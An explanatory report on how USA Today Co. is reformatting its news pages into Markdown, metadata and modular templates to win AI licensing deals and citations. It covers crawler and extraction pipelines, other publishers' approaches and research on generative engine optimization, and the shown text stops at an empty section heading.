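# How USA Today Co. is reformatting its journalism for AI systems to win licensing deals

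## What USA Today Co. is testing and why

USA Today Co., the largest newspaper group in the United States, is testing new web page formats that AI systems can read more easily. It hopes this will help it sell more licences to AI companies, some of which pay publishers to use their articles. Digiday, a trade publication on media and advertising, made the tests public on 26 August 2026 in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*. The report's main source was Kara Chiles, USA Today Co.'s senior vice-president of product management. On an earnings call on 6 August, chairman and chief executive Mike Reed had told investors that "we have to create and format content for humans and for machines".

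Reed told investors that machine-readable content would prepare the company for future licences and add value to the ones it has already sold. Such content is laid out so that software can distinguish the article and the facts about it from the rest of the page. Reed expected more AI deals before the end of 2026 and said staff were working on the reformatting "by the hour".

Chiles gave slightly more detail about the work. The company is experimenting with converting web pages into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and is reworking its page templates and metadata (labelled facts such as an article's author and date). It is also testing whether crawlers handle guides and stories assembled from several modules better than traditional standalone articles, since those formats may appear more often in AI products. It is collecting data on which bots visit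 its pages, how often its content appears in AI products, how many readers arrive from them and which of its articles Google's AI Overviews cite. Chiles told Digiday that most of the work is "probably not going to be recognizable to the human end user".

### The company

USA Today Co. was called Gannett until late 2025. It publishes the national daily USA Today and more than 200 local titles in the United States, and it owns Newsquest, which publishes local news in the United Kingdom. Its LocaliQ division sells digital marketing services to small and medium-sized businesses. Subscription Insider's *USA TODAY Co. Reports FY 2025 Results and 2026 Outlook* (2026) lists the group's 2025 revenue as $2.302 billion and its net income as $1.7 million.

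More than half of that revenue still comes from print, which is shrinking. PPC Land (2026), an advertising industry news site, reported that digital revenue made up 47.4% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company owed $970.5 million at the end of June. Licence fees appeal to a publisher in that position because it can resell articles it already has at little extra cost.

The company may also be able to sell AI companies local news that they cannot easily find elsewhere. Ameet Shah, a partner at Prohaska Consulting, told Digiday that reformatting can be worthwhile for publishers with unique content, such as USA Today's mix of national and local news. He expects the practice to spread slowly, starting with large and niche publishers and perhaps reaching others as they redesign their sites. USA Today Co. is an early adopter but not the first, as Time and The Economist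 are already experimenting with parallel versions of their sites for AI agents.

### Crawlers, answer engines and licences

An *AI crawler*, or AI bot, is a program that automatically fetches web pages for an AI company. It requests a page's code much as a browser does, then passes the text to other software. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, and publishers mostly welcomed them. *Journalism Is Being Rebuilt for Buyers Without Browsers* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the old arrangement as a bargain in which publishers let machines index their pages in return for readers, who brought in subscriptions and advertising.

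*Answer engines* weaken that bargain. Products such as ChatGPT search and Google's AI Overviews answer questions in their own words, often with links to their sources. Someone who asks when a local election takes place gets the date right away and has little reason to click. The publisher that supplied the date may get no visit, and therefore no chance to show an ad or offer a subscription.

AI companies use a publisher's text in two ways. In *training*, they collect text in bulk and use it to build or adjust a model. The text influences the model's numerical settings, but the model does not normally look up the original article when it answers. An article published this morning cannot affect a model whose training ended last month. *Retrieval* happens when somebody asks a question. The answer engine searches an index or fetches pages live, then adds passages that seem relevant to the model's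 input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and can cite them. News depends heavily on retrieval because much of its value lies in being recent.

A *content licence* is a contract in which a publisher permits stated uses of its text, usually for money. It can cover training, retrieval or both. It can also set terms for the archive, how much text an answer may reproduce, credit and links, and the format in which the publisher delivers its articles. Clean, labelled text takes less work for the licensee to use. On the August call, Reed said he wanted "recurring, long-term relationships" and spoke of the value of "trusted real time content". His wording suggests retrieval more than training, because a company that trains a model on an archive may need to buy it only once, whereas an answer engine needs new articles every day.

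A licence is also easier to sell when the text is hard to get without one. USA Today Co. blocks AI bots by default and admits those it has approved, which shuts out about 99% of the bots that identify themselves.

Chiles described the format tests as part of the company's strategy for *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which some publishers call answer engine optimization (AEO). GEO means changing content so that answer engines find, use and cite it more often. It grew out of search engine optimization, which brings visits by getting pages to rank highly in search results. GEO's payoff is less certain because a citation under a complete answer may bring very few visits.

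Reed and Chiles described the same work with different goals: he spoke of licences, which AI companies pay for, and she spoke mostly of discoverability, which earns nothing by itself. Better discoverability could lead to licence income, because an AI company might pay more for a source it often uses to answer questions, and a contract that pays by use would bring in more as use grows. Digiday reports that some publishers also see visibility in AI search as a way to help sell GEO services to brands. That would be advertising income, which a publisher could earn without signing a new licence. USA Today Co. has released no figures for any of these effects.

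### Falling traffic and advertising

A shrinking audience is part of the pressure behind the tests. USA Today Co. averaged 158 million monthly unique visitors in the second quarter of 2026, down from 180 million in the first, according to PPC Land. About 107 million of the 158 million came from its American sites and 51 million from its British ones. A year earlier, the company had reported 129 million and 52 million in a release on Business Wire (2025), so nearly all of the year's loss came from the American sites.

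The fall was also abrupt. By USA TODAY Co.'s figures, the audience had slipped only from 187 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 179 million in the fourth before it lost 22 million visitors in one quarter. Kristin Roberts, who runs the USA Today Media division, attributed this to fewer referrals from traditional search as people change how they find content. That is plausible, but it is harder to say how much of the change comes from AI. PPC Land cites a randomized study in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%, but also a study of 44 large American publishers whose combined search traffic had risen 5% since AI Overviews appeared, with the gains going mainly to institutional brands. USA Today is surely a well-known brand, and its audience fell anyway. Search can still bring it many readers on the right subject. The network's coverage of the 2026 football World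 Cup drew 97 million page views, with nearly 65% of that traffic coming from search.

Digital advertising revenue also fell 9.2% in the second quarter, from $87.9 million a year earlier to $79.8 million. When an analyst pressed her on the cause, chief financial officer Trisha Gosser named three factors that she called "fairly equal in size": the effect of search on the business, the loss of a partner in programmatic advertising (the automated sale of advertising space), and an unnamed platform's policy change, which hurt a company that supplies USA Today Co. with sponsored links.

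If the three causes contributed equally to the year-on-year fall of $8.1 million, each accounted for about $2.7 million in the quarter, or half of one per cent of the company's total revenue of $536.3 million. The true figure for lost search traffic is probably somewhat larger, because growth in premium advertising sales offset part of the loss. Even so, lost search traffic had cost the company a modest sum in advertising by the middle of 2026. By comparison, the accounting line that includes AI licensing, syndication and other content income brought in $20.4 million in the same quarter.

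In the third quarter, the audience recovered slightly, to 161 million, but digital advertising fell 13.9% from a year earlier, according to Griffin (2026) in *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Gosser again blamed search and the departed partner, and this time she also named Google's spam policy, which had reduced revenue from outside vendors. Google is therefore very likely the platform she left unnamed in August. If so, two of the three causes involve Google, though only one concerns how people search.

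The damage is concentrated in what the company calls indirect advertising, which covers programmatic sales and sponsored content recommendations. That business shrank 32% in the third quarter and now brings in about $100 million a year, less than 5% of the company's revenue. Advertising sold by the company's own staff returned to growth. Reformatting makes commercial sense mainly as a way to earn money from machines' use of the articles, replacing some of the revenue that visits used to bring. Publishing in Markdown will not bring back a programmatic partner or change a spam policy, and an answer engine that reads an article more easily may send no more visitors than before.

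Reed has already begun to play down the visitor count. He said in August that what matters is the revenue the company earns from each visitor, whether it has 180 million of them or 140 million. That argument is convenient for a company with a falling audience, but its subscription results partly support it. Digital-only subscriptions fell 16% in the year to June, to 1,442,000, while revenue from them rose 6.8% because the average subscriber paid about a third more.

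The company also runs its own answer engine, DeeperDive, which it built with the advertising company Taboola. DeeperDive has been open to readers of USA Today Network sites since September 2025, and by August 2026 they had asked it more than 50 million questions. Reed said that pages with DeeperDive kept readers longer and earned more advertising revenue per session than pages without it, but he gave no figures for the difference.

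### What the company has not disclosed

Digiday said it was unclear which approaches USA Today Co. would take, and Chiles herself spoke of "a moving target". The company has not said which formats it will adopt, how many titles will use them, or what the budget is. Converting only USA Today's national site would be a much smaller undertaking than converting more than 200 local titles, but the local reporting is harder for an AI company to replace. Shah called such work an investment, and USA Today Co. is now short of money to invest. In late September and early October, it cut jobs and other costs under a programme to save $100 million a year.

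USA Today Co. has published no test results either, and any results will need careful interpretation. If guides attract more citations than news stories, the cause could be their subject matter or their structure, because guides tend to answer lasting questions that people often ask answer engines. A cleaner test would present the same articles in two formats and count the citations for each. Chiles did not describe the tests in enough detail to show whether the company is doing this.

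It is equally uncertain how much format matters to AI companies when they decide whether to buy. PPC Land described the reformatting as a technical prerequisite for further agreements. But USA Today Co. had already signed deals with Meta and Microsoft, and income from them lifted its first-quarter 2026 results months before Reed told investors that the conversion was still under way. A finished machine-readable edition was evidently not a condition of those deals, though it might raise the price of future ones or make them quicker to carry out.

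Since August, the company has added more detail about licences than about formats. At an investor conference on 8 September it listed content licensing and syndication among its five digital revenue streams, according to Quartr's *USA TODAY (TDAY) investor relations material* (2026). The closest it came to an update on the tests was in its third-quarter results in November, when it named branded content "designed to be discoverable by AI tools", in Griffin's words, as one focus of its advertising business. Reed said then that he expected to announce at least one AI licensing agreement, and possibly two, before the end of the year, though he acknowledged that such deals had slowed across the industry. The company had left its forecast for the year unchanged in August but lowered it in November, and Gosser gave the timing of the expected AI deals as one reason.

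## How a news page is converted for AI systems

Answer engines already convert web pages for their own use. A language model works on text, but most of what a news site sends to a browser is code for layout, advertising and tracking, so the AI company's software strips the page down first. A publisher that supplies a machine-readable version does part of this work itself, probably more accurately, because it knows which words belong to the article. It doesn't control most of the later steps.

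An invented story from a local paper shows where conversion goes wrong. The story reports that the city council has postponed a vote on repairing a bridge. The page has a photograph whose caption names two council members, a table comparing the costs of three repair plans, and an advertisement between the first two paragraphs. The next morning, the paper corrects one of the costs.

### From the publishing system to the answer

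The paper's publishing system stores the headline, byline, date, body text and caption in separate fields. A template combines these with menus, advertising slots and scripts to produce HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. An AI crawler that requests the story's address normally receives the same HTML. Many AI crawlers do not run the scripts, however, so they miss any text that the scripts would load in a browser.

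Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* tested whether 12 AI assistants run the JavaScript on a page. Each assistant was given its own page, with a false reference number in the HTML and a script that replaced it with the real one. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok reported the false number, while Mistral and four Chinese assistants reported the real one. Each assistant got only one prompt, but the server logs recorded which of them had run the script, so the result does not depend on what the assistants reported.

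Many background crawlers ignore the scripts on a web page, so they miss any text those scripts load. Gaylard (2026), in *How AI Crawlers Read Websites and Why Your Content Might Be Hidden*, lists the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among those that ignore scripts, and those of Google, Microsoft and Apple among those that run them. The web hosting company Vercel had found much the same split in *The rise of the AI crawler*. On one shop page that Gaylard measured, a crawler that ignored scripts received only 31% of the readable text. If a local paper uses scripts to show costs in an interactive chart, many AI systems will never receive those costs.

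Next, a program called an *extractor* tries to keep the article and discard everything else. *HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) found that an average web page contained more than 80,000 tokens, the short words and word fragments that a language model reads. Over 90% of those tokens were styling code, scripts, comments and other material with no meaning for a reader.

Extractors work well on ordinary articles. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared 13 of them, and the best scored about 0.93 on articles, where 1 means extracting exactly the right words. But extractors differ in how they balance keeping wanted text against excluding unwanted text. Across all page types, Trafilatura, a popular extractor, included only 6.6% of the unwanted snippets Foley checked for but missed about 30% of the wanted ones. Resiliparse missed fewer wanted snippets but included 22.8% of the unwanted ones.

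Extraction mainly loses content outside paragraphs. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) took several thousand questions answerable from Wikipedia and traced the supporting evidence from the page's HTML to the model. Extraction lost 1% of the fragments from paragraphs, 16% of those from table cells, 40% from figure captions and 44% from table captions. In one case the extractor emptied a table cell because it contained a list, and the model named the director of *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* as the film's producer. News pages differ from Wikipedia's, but in the bridge story the council members' names and the repair costs are most at risk. A correction in its own box may also disappear, because its code can closely resemble that of a newsletter promotion.

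The software then cuts the text into passages, or *chunks*. Hua and colleagues used chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, so a long article is split into several. A chunk from the middle of the bridge story may include the council's vote "on Thursday" but not the date needed to tell which Thursday. Chunking also further damages tables. Of the table cells that survived word for word, 31% were in a chunk without the table's main column headings, which leaves a number with no label.

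Cutting a page into chunks can also separate sponsored text from its label, making it look like the publisher's own words. Many advertisements load by script, so AI crawlers never receive them, but sponsored text in the page itself goes through the same process as the article. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, points out that a label at the top of a long sponsored block does not reach the chunks cut from its middle.

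The software computes a list of numbers that represents each chunk's meaning and stores it in an index, often beside an ordinary keyword index. The index holds the page as it was on the day of the crawl, so the indexed bridge story still has the wrong cost until the crawler returns.

When somebody asks what the repairs will cost, the answer engine searches the index, ranks the results and passes a few chunks to the model. Google also uses query fan-out, in which its model generates several related searches from one question. Finding the right page is easier than getting the right passage to the model. Hua and colleagues' system had the right page among its top ten chunks for 92.7% of the questions that the source could answer, but the supporting evidence reached the model word for word for only 59.5%. For 715 questions, a single stored chunk held all the missing evidence. When the researchers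 gave the model that chunk, its accuracy on those questions rose from 49.1% to 78.5%.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages and may cite them. Some systems skip the index and fetch a page live, but that does not guarantee the current text. According to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the tool Claude uses to open pages, the tool keeps copies to save time and may return an old version. Its citations point to exact positions in the fetched text, so a citation can match the copy but link to a page where the newspaper has since changed a figure.

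### Markdown copies

Markdown is the only file format that USA Today Co. has named. It marks a heading with a hash sign and a list item with a dash, and omits nearly all of HTML's other code. AI companies' own tools already produce it. *AICC* (2025) describes a very large collection of web text for training models. To build it, each page is sorted into titles, paragraphs, tables and other units, which are then converted mainly to Markdown because the format is simple and expressive enough.

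A much shortened version of the bridge story might look like this in HTML:

```html
<nav class="site-nav"><a href="/news">News</a> <a href="/sports">Sports</a></nav>
<article class="story story--standard">
<h1 class="story-headline" id="headline">Council delays vote on Mill Street bridge</h1>
<p class="byline">By <a href="/staff/ana-ortiz">Ana Ortiz</a></p>
<time class="story-date" datetime="2026-11-12">Nov. 12, 2026</time>
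<div class="ad-slot" data-unit="story-top-1"></div>
<p class="story-text">The city council voted 5-2 on Thursday to put off its decision on the bridge until Jan. 14.</p>
<p class="story-text">Repairs would cost $4.2 million.</p>
<p class="correction">Correction: An earlier version gave the wrong cost.</p>
</article>
<script src="/js/comments.js"></script>
```

In Markdown, with the metadata in a block at the top, it becomes:

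```markdown
---
title: Council delays vote on Mill Street bridge
author: Ana Ortiz
published: 2026-11-12
corrected: 2026-11-13
correction: An earlier version gave the wrong cost.
---

# Council delays vote on Mill Street bridge

The city council voted 5-2 on Thursday to put off its decision on the bridge until Jan. 14.

Repairs would cost $4.2 million.
```

The HTML has about 700 characters and the Markdown about 340. According to Anthropic's documentation, a 10-kilobyte page is roughly 2,500 tokens, or four characters per token. At that rate, converting the story from HTML to Markdown reduces the token count from about 175 to 85, or by just over half. These numbers are only illustrative, and the metadata block makes up half of the Markdown here but would be a tiny part of a full-length article.

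Real pages carry far more code, so the published size reductions are larger. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, announced an automatic converter in the blog post *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026), which gives figures for the post itself. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports a test by the developer Vincent Schmalbach, who requested one Time article first as a browser and then as Anthropic's crawler. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* compares two formats returned by Anthropic's tool, using sizes that Claude estimated.

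| Page | HTML | Markdown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare blog post | 16,180 tokens | 3,150 tokens | about 80% |
| Time health article | 303,235 bytes | 13,409 bytes | about 96% |
| Software documentation page | about 14,000 characters | about 5,000 characters | 60–65% |

The first two rows exaggerate what a licensee would save, because they compare Markdown with raw code that few AI companies would give to a model. Cloudflare itself calls converting HTML to Markdown a common step in AI systems. *EcoGEO*, a 2026 study of AI search agents, used test pages written directly in Markdown and found them substantially the same as what its agent's crawler produced from the equivalent HTML. So on a plain article, a licensee with a good extractor mainly avoids the work of extraction and the errors that come with it.

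A publisher's Markdown is more useful when the licensee's software is crude or works under a tight limit. In the test of Claude's fetch tool, a 5,000-token cap cut off one page partway through its navigation links, before the content began.

### What Markdown can lose

Tan and colleagues argued in 2024 that models should receive cleaned-up HTML instead of plain text, because some HTML tags carry meaning. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 400 questions from each of six collections, supplying web pages in different formats. On one collection, whose questions require facts from several documents, the model answered 42.25% correctly from cleaned HTML, 41% from plain text, 39% from Markdown and 28% from raw HTML. Markdown also did worse than both cleaned HTML and plain text on the other four collections with short answers.

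The gaps between the formats are small. In that example, cleaned HTML beat Markdown by 13 questions out of 400. The Markdown converter also left in more clutter than the HTML cleaner, removing 90% of the original tokens compared with 94%, so a poor converter may partly explain the result.

Later test results for HTML have been weaker. *PIXELRAG* (2026) tested a system that used raw HTML for both indexing and reading, and it did worse than plain text on nearly every benchmark. It found the right material about as often, but the tags overwhelmed the model reading it. Hua and colleagues retested HtmlRAG on 7,851 questions, and it answered 70.3% correctly, compared with 70.7% for ordinary chunks of text.

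Hua and colleagues got a clear improvement, to 75.7%, by attaching the page title, section headings and column headings to each table row or paragraph. Without those labels, the same rows and paragraphs gave less than half the gain. Models seem to need the information that HTML's structure conveys more than the tags themselves. A publisher can supply that information in Markdown if its converter reads tables correctly, which is difficult because web tables often have merged cells and several rows of headings. Matching each cell to the first row of headings, in the order of the code, mislabelled or dropped something in 32.5% of the table rows that Hua and colleagues examined.

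In a newspaper group's coverage, this matters most for election results, sports statistics and school ratings. A publisher could reduce the risk by repeating the important figures in sentences, which extractors rarely lose.

### Metadata and schema.org markup

USA Today Co. has also mentioned metadata but hasn't said which facts it will label or how. The usual vocabulary for such labels is schema.org, which the major search engines launched in 2011. It has standard labels for details such as an article's author, publication date, last change and corrections. Publishers usually put these labels in a block of JSON-LD code that readers don't see.

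An extractor that keeps only visible text discards the JSON-LD block, along with the author and date unless they also appear on the page. Even when the block survives, it may help less than publishers hope. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (Volpini, Raad and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on 349 questions about material from four websites. On a five-point scale, accuracy averaged 3.62 with plain pages, 3.89 with JSON-LD added, and 4.69 with redesigned pages that presented the same data in a written summary, visible links and instructions for AI agents.

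The researchers work for WordLift, which sells structured data services, and they took the correct answers from the same data that the redesigned pages displayed. They acknowledge that this may have favoured those pages. The comparison still suggests that publishers should put important facts where the model will read them, such as the top of a Markdown file, as well as in hidden code. According to its guide for website owners, Google requires no structured data for its generative search features but recommends keeping it for other search results.

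Converting a page does not add missing metadata. Cloudflare's published sample begins with a description, a title and an image address but no author or date. Photographs often have even less metadata. The IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, checked 20 images from Time's site and found no creator, caption, credit or copyright information in any of them.

Metadata could also keep an advertisement's label attached to its text. Fast Company Middle East argues that disclosures have to be data that a model can use to identify commercial material and alert the user when it has affected an answer. No settled standard requires AI systems to do this.

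### Templates built from modules

The third thing USA Today Co. has named is its formats and templates, including guides and stories made of several modules. The bridge story might have one module on the vote, another on the costs and a third on what happens in January, each with its own heading. If the software cuts the page between modules, each chunk makes sense by itself. An editor can also update the module on costs without rewriting the rest.

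However, existing extractors may handle modular pages less well. Foley's tests did not include modular news stories, but the best score fell from 0.93 on articles to 0.84 on business pages whose content is spread over many sections, and to 0.71 on pages that list many items. A program that looks for one main block of text may take a single module and miss the others. USA Today Co. would be wise to keep all the modules inside one article element or to supply a Markdown copy, which needs no extraction.

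Google advises against splitting up articles to suit its systems. According to its guide, those systems can pick out the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. USA Today Co. is still testing whether modular pages get more citations from other companies' systems.

### The llms.txt index file

llms.txt is a Markdown file at a fixed place on a website that lists the site's most important pages for AI systems. A longer companion file, llms-full.txt, contains the full text of those pages. llms.txt often comes up in discussions of machine-readable sites, but USA Today Co. has not mentioned it. specification.website's *Agent Readiness* recommends llms.txt, now in its second version, but notes that it is still a convention, not a ratified standard.

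Cloudflare uses both files for its technical manuals. *AI consumability* explains that the company's main index links to a smaller index for each product, which lists every page in Markdown. This works well for manuals because their pages change slowly. A newspaper would have to update its list many times a day, so the file would be more useful for lasting guides and archives than for daily news such as a council vote.

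The larger doubt is whether anyone will read the llms.txt file. Search Engine Roundtable reported in June 2026 that Google had updated its guide to state that Search ignores these files, which neither help nor harm a site's ranking. But according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's llms.txt guidance depends on which product you ask*, Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, does consider the file when it checks how well a site works for AI agents that use a browser.

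### A different format at the same address

A publisher can give the Markdown copy of each page its own address, as Cloudflare does by adding "index.md" to the address of a manual page. It can also use one address for both versions and have the server select which format to send.

A site can provide Markdown to AI systems through *content negotiation*, in which a program's request for a page includes a line listing the formats it prefers. If that line lists Markdown, Cloudflare's converter fetches the site's HTML, converts it and returns it with an estimated token count. Browsers that ask for HTML still get HTML. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, already request pages this way.

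When Cloudflare launched the converter, each converted page carried a signal that permitted AI training, search and use in AI answers. Cloudflare promised to add custom settings later. A publisher seeking licensing deals, such as USA Today Co., would not want to give that permission by default.

The other way is to recognise the bot and send it Markdown whether or not it requested that format. This works with crawlers that never request a particular format, but it resembles *cloaking*, showing a search engine different content from what people see, which Google has long penalised. A faithful copy with the menus removed seems easy to defend, but a copy containing material that readers never see is harder to defend. USA Today Co. has not disclosed how it would serve its Markdown.

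### Feeds, APIs and MCP servers

A licensee can get articles without fetching web pages. With a *feed*, the publisher sends each new or changed article in a fixed format. With an *API* (application programming interface), the licensee's software requests specific articles, such as every story about a certain town since Monday. A server for the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced, gives a model tools it can call while generating an answer, such as a tool for searching the archive.

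These methods take text straight from the publishing system, without the page's menus, scripts and advertising slots. They also let a publisher send corrections and deletions immediately, instead of waiting for a crawler to return. The AI company still splits, indexes and selects the text, and can lose headings and dates in the process. The consulting firm BCG, in *How to structure website content for LLM discovery*, compares such feeds to the ones shops send to Google and Meta, and notes that consistent fields matter more than clever writing for systems that subscribe to data.

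WebMCP, a newer variant from Google and Microsoft, lets a website share structured data directly with an AI agent that visits it. An executive at a major news publisher told Digiday (*How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web*) that the company was experimenting with WebMCP, partly because serving bots this way costs less than sending them full pages. The executive also expected the publisher's own AI tools to benefit.

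USA Today Co. has not announced any of this for AI licensees. It already sells syndicated content, so it may well have feeds it could adapt. Direct delivery would suit the long-term licences Reed wants. Any of these formats could also carry machine-readable licence terms, such as the Really Simple Licensing that Brinsa describes.

### What Time and The Economist have built

Time has gone furthest in converting its pages for AI systems. In June 2026 it began blocking AI bots by default and allowing in about 70 of them, according to the newsletter News Machines. Those bots receive Markdown versions of all its pages, while people get the full site. Digiday first named TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI companies, as the firm behind the conversion, but its later report, *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, credits Mobian, an advertising technology company. TollBit says conversion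 reduces token use by 90% on average and that fetching a page takes a quarter of a second, compared with more than a minute to scrape and process a large HTML page. TollBit has a commercial interest in these figures, which, like Cloudflare's, use the unprocessed HTML page as the baseline.

Neither report explained how the pages reach the bots, so Lane requested them himself. Time recognises AI bots at the edge of its network and sends them a different document from the same address. When Lane requested an article as a browser would, he received 264 kilobytes of HTML. When he used the names of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's bots, he received Markdown with a metadata block and a code comment naming Mobian. Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers got the same HTML as human readers.

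About a quarter of the Time Markdown pages that Lane fetched also contained an advertisement between the headline and the article. On those pages, the advertisement made up 41% to 70% of the document. Each advertisement was labeled, but on most of the pages the sponsor's text was longer than the journalism. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* quotes Schmalbach calling the result a layer "written entirely for machines".

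The Economist has been far more cautious. Digiday's *The Economist prepares for a two‑track internet* describes tests on marketing copy and business sales material that were already outside the paywall. Josh Muncke, the group's vice-president of generative AI, said that agents want "clear structure, questions and answers, ideally text", so a sales pitch gets a glossy version for people and a plain question-and-answer version for machines. Muncke called the work "first, tentative experiments". In late July, a conference session listed by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, still described The Economist as "preparing" for a two-track internet.

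The difference follows from how the two magazines earn money. Time removed the paywall from its archive in 2023, so Markdown copies give away little that was not already free. The Economist relies on subscriptions, so it has to decide how much of its journalism to let agents read. USA Today Co. has both a large free audience and paying subscribers, and has not explained how it would treat subscriber-only articles.

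Scott Messer, an independent consultant to publishers, doubts that most of them should build for agents. He told Digiday that they should do so only if they believe that being discovered by these systems has value. Without clicks, advertising impressions or payments, publishers spend money on the work and earn nothing from it.

### When the two versions drift apart

If a page has a separate Markdown copy, both versions have to be kept correct. Suppose the local paper makes and stores the copy when the bridge story first appears. The next morning an editor corrects the bridge's cost on the web page, but nothing updates the copy, so AI systems still get the wrong figure. The editor is unlikely to notice because editors do not normally look at the Markdown.

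*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) sensibly proposes producing both versions of a page from the same store of content and varying only how the site delivers them. Cloudflare achieves a similar effect by converting the page each time it is requested, but the copy inherits any fault in the HTML. Producing both versions from the publishing system's fields would be better because those fields already store the correction, date and caption separately.

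Drift can affect a site's rules as well as its articles. Time magazine's llms.txt file allows OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and disallows everyone else, but Lane found that the magazine's servers sent Markdown to every Anthropic bot he tried. Somebody had changed either the file or the servers without changing the other.

Publishers can look for such faults by requesting their own pages as a bot would and comparing the results, but the test is easy to get wrong. Lane's first attempt seemed to show that Time was blocking several OpenAI and Anthropic bots, but the same requests worked when he sent them with different software. His first program could load the pages under a browser's name but not under a bot's. Time's bot protection apparently refuses requests made under a bot's name if the connection looks like that of a simple script.

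Even if the publisher's Markdown copy is perfect, AI companies may still use an older version of the story. The old cost for the bridge may remain in an answer engine's index until the next crawl, or in a fetch tool's stored copy for as long as the AI company keeps it. If a company has already trained a model on the story, the publisher cannot correct the model. A licence could require the AI company to apply corrections within a set time, which would probably improve accuracy more than the choice of format.

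## Whether format affects what AI systems cite

Since 2023, researchers have studied why answer engines cite some pages and not others. They have found fairly consistently that these engines cite pages whose words match the question. The evidence that format matters by itself is much weaker, and little of it comes from news.

### What the company measures

Publishers generally get figures for bot visits, AI impressions, referrals and citations in AI Overviews in similar ways, but Digiday did not report how USA Today Co. counts them.

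Data on bot visits come from server logs, which record the page, the time and the name the bot gives. The logs can't identify bots that pose as ordinary browsers. They also don't show what happens after a visit, since an AI company may fetch a story once and use it in thousands of answers or in none. USA Today Co. blocks nearly all self-identified bots, so its logs for most of them contain only refused requests, which can't show whether a bot would have handled a modular story better than a standard one.

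An *AI impression* usually means one appearance of a publisher's content in an AI answer. Google's Search Console, a free service for website owners, includes a report on Google's own generative AI features. For other answer engines, publishers rely on monitoring services that send the same questions every day and count the links in the answers. These counts depend heavily on the questions chosen. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a test of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned only 3.3% in answers to general questions about their category. Similarly, asking what USA Today reported about a storm will probably produce a higher count than asking about the storm alone.

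Leaving out answers that have no links also overstates how often a publisher is cited. In one configuration that Martinez describes, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. A publisher linked in 10% of the remaining answers is therefore linked in about 4% of all answers. Monitoring through an API can add further error, because the API may not behave like the app that readers use. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared several stand-ins for ChatGPT's own web search. The pages that OpenAI's API retrieved included more of ChatGPT's sources than the pages it cited, but also more false matches.

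Analytics software measures referral traffic by recording the site or app that sent each visitor. This measure misses people who read an AI answer without clicking, and it rises when the AI product itself grows. In one field study in Martinez's survey, a website altered some of its pages for answer engines, and its visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unaltered pages also rose 3.5-fold. After allowing for the general trend, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82. A conservative check against other periods gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance could explain the estimated increase.

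To count citations in AI Overviews, a publisher or its supplier runs a list of searches and records the links. Google shows overviews for only some searches. In one audit, they appeared for 13.7% of trending searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Timing also matters for news, because a count taken an hour after publication could miss most overviews. Barry Adams, a search consultant to news publishers, said in Digiday's *How USA Today Co. is trying to beat AI Overviews* (2026) that he had seen them appear within about four hours of a news event and never later than half a day, though he knew of no solid data.

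The comparison of guides and modular stories with standard articles rests on these same counts, so it has the same gaps.

### The first GEO experiments changed words, not formats

Much of the industry's confidence in GEO goes back to a 2023 paper, *GEO*, by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, who named the practice and built the first large test of it. They collected 10,000 questions and the text of the top five Google results for each. For every question in the test portion, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, such as adding quotations, adding statistics or simplifying the language. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, then answered the question from the five pages, with citations.

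The main score was a page's share of the words in the answer. Each sentence counted towards the page it cited, with a weight that fell exponentially to about 37% by the last sentence. An unaltered page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised that to 27.2, statistics to 25.2, and references to other sources to 24.6. Repeating keywords from the question, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7.

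The often repeated claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the rise from 19.3 to 27.2. That rise measures a page's share of an answer when the model has already been given the page. It does not show that 40% more answers cite the page or that more people visit it. A follow-up test on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, had the same limit because the researchers uploaded the texts as files instead of letting Perplexity find them.

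A newspaper could not copy some of the rewrites. In one published example, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about work, with no source for the figure.

The larger problem for USA Today Co. is that the experiment did not test format. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the HTML, the page template and any schema markup before giving the model the text. Their results are evidence about quotations and statistics, which good news stories often contain already, but not about Markdown.

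Later tests of rewriting have been less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most methods largely ineffective. By Martinez's account, it tested them on about 1,900 questions in six subject areas, and only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain. None of those gains came in question answering, the task closest to what a news reader does. Moving a page higher among the model's sources worked much better than rewriting it.

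Rewriting a page can also reduce its citations. In the SAGEO Arena benchmark, which Martinez also reviews, rewritten pages had to be retrieved from a set of 171,003 documents before a model could read them. Pages with optimised body text appeared in the top 20 results about 9% less often, and final citations fell by 6%. The earlier experiments could not have detected this because they gave the pages directly to the model.

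### Experiments that changed structure

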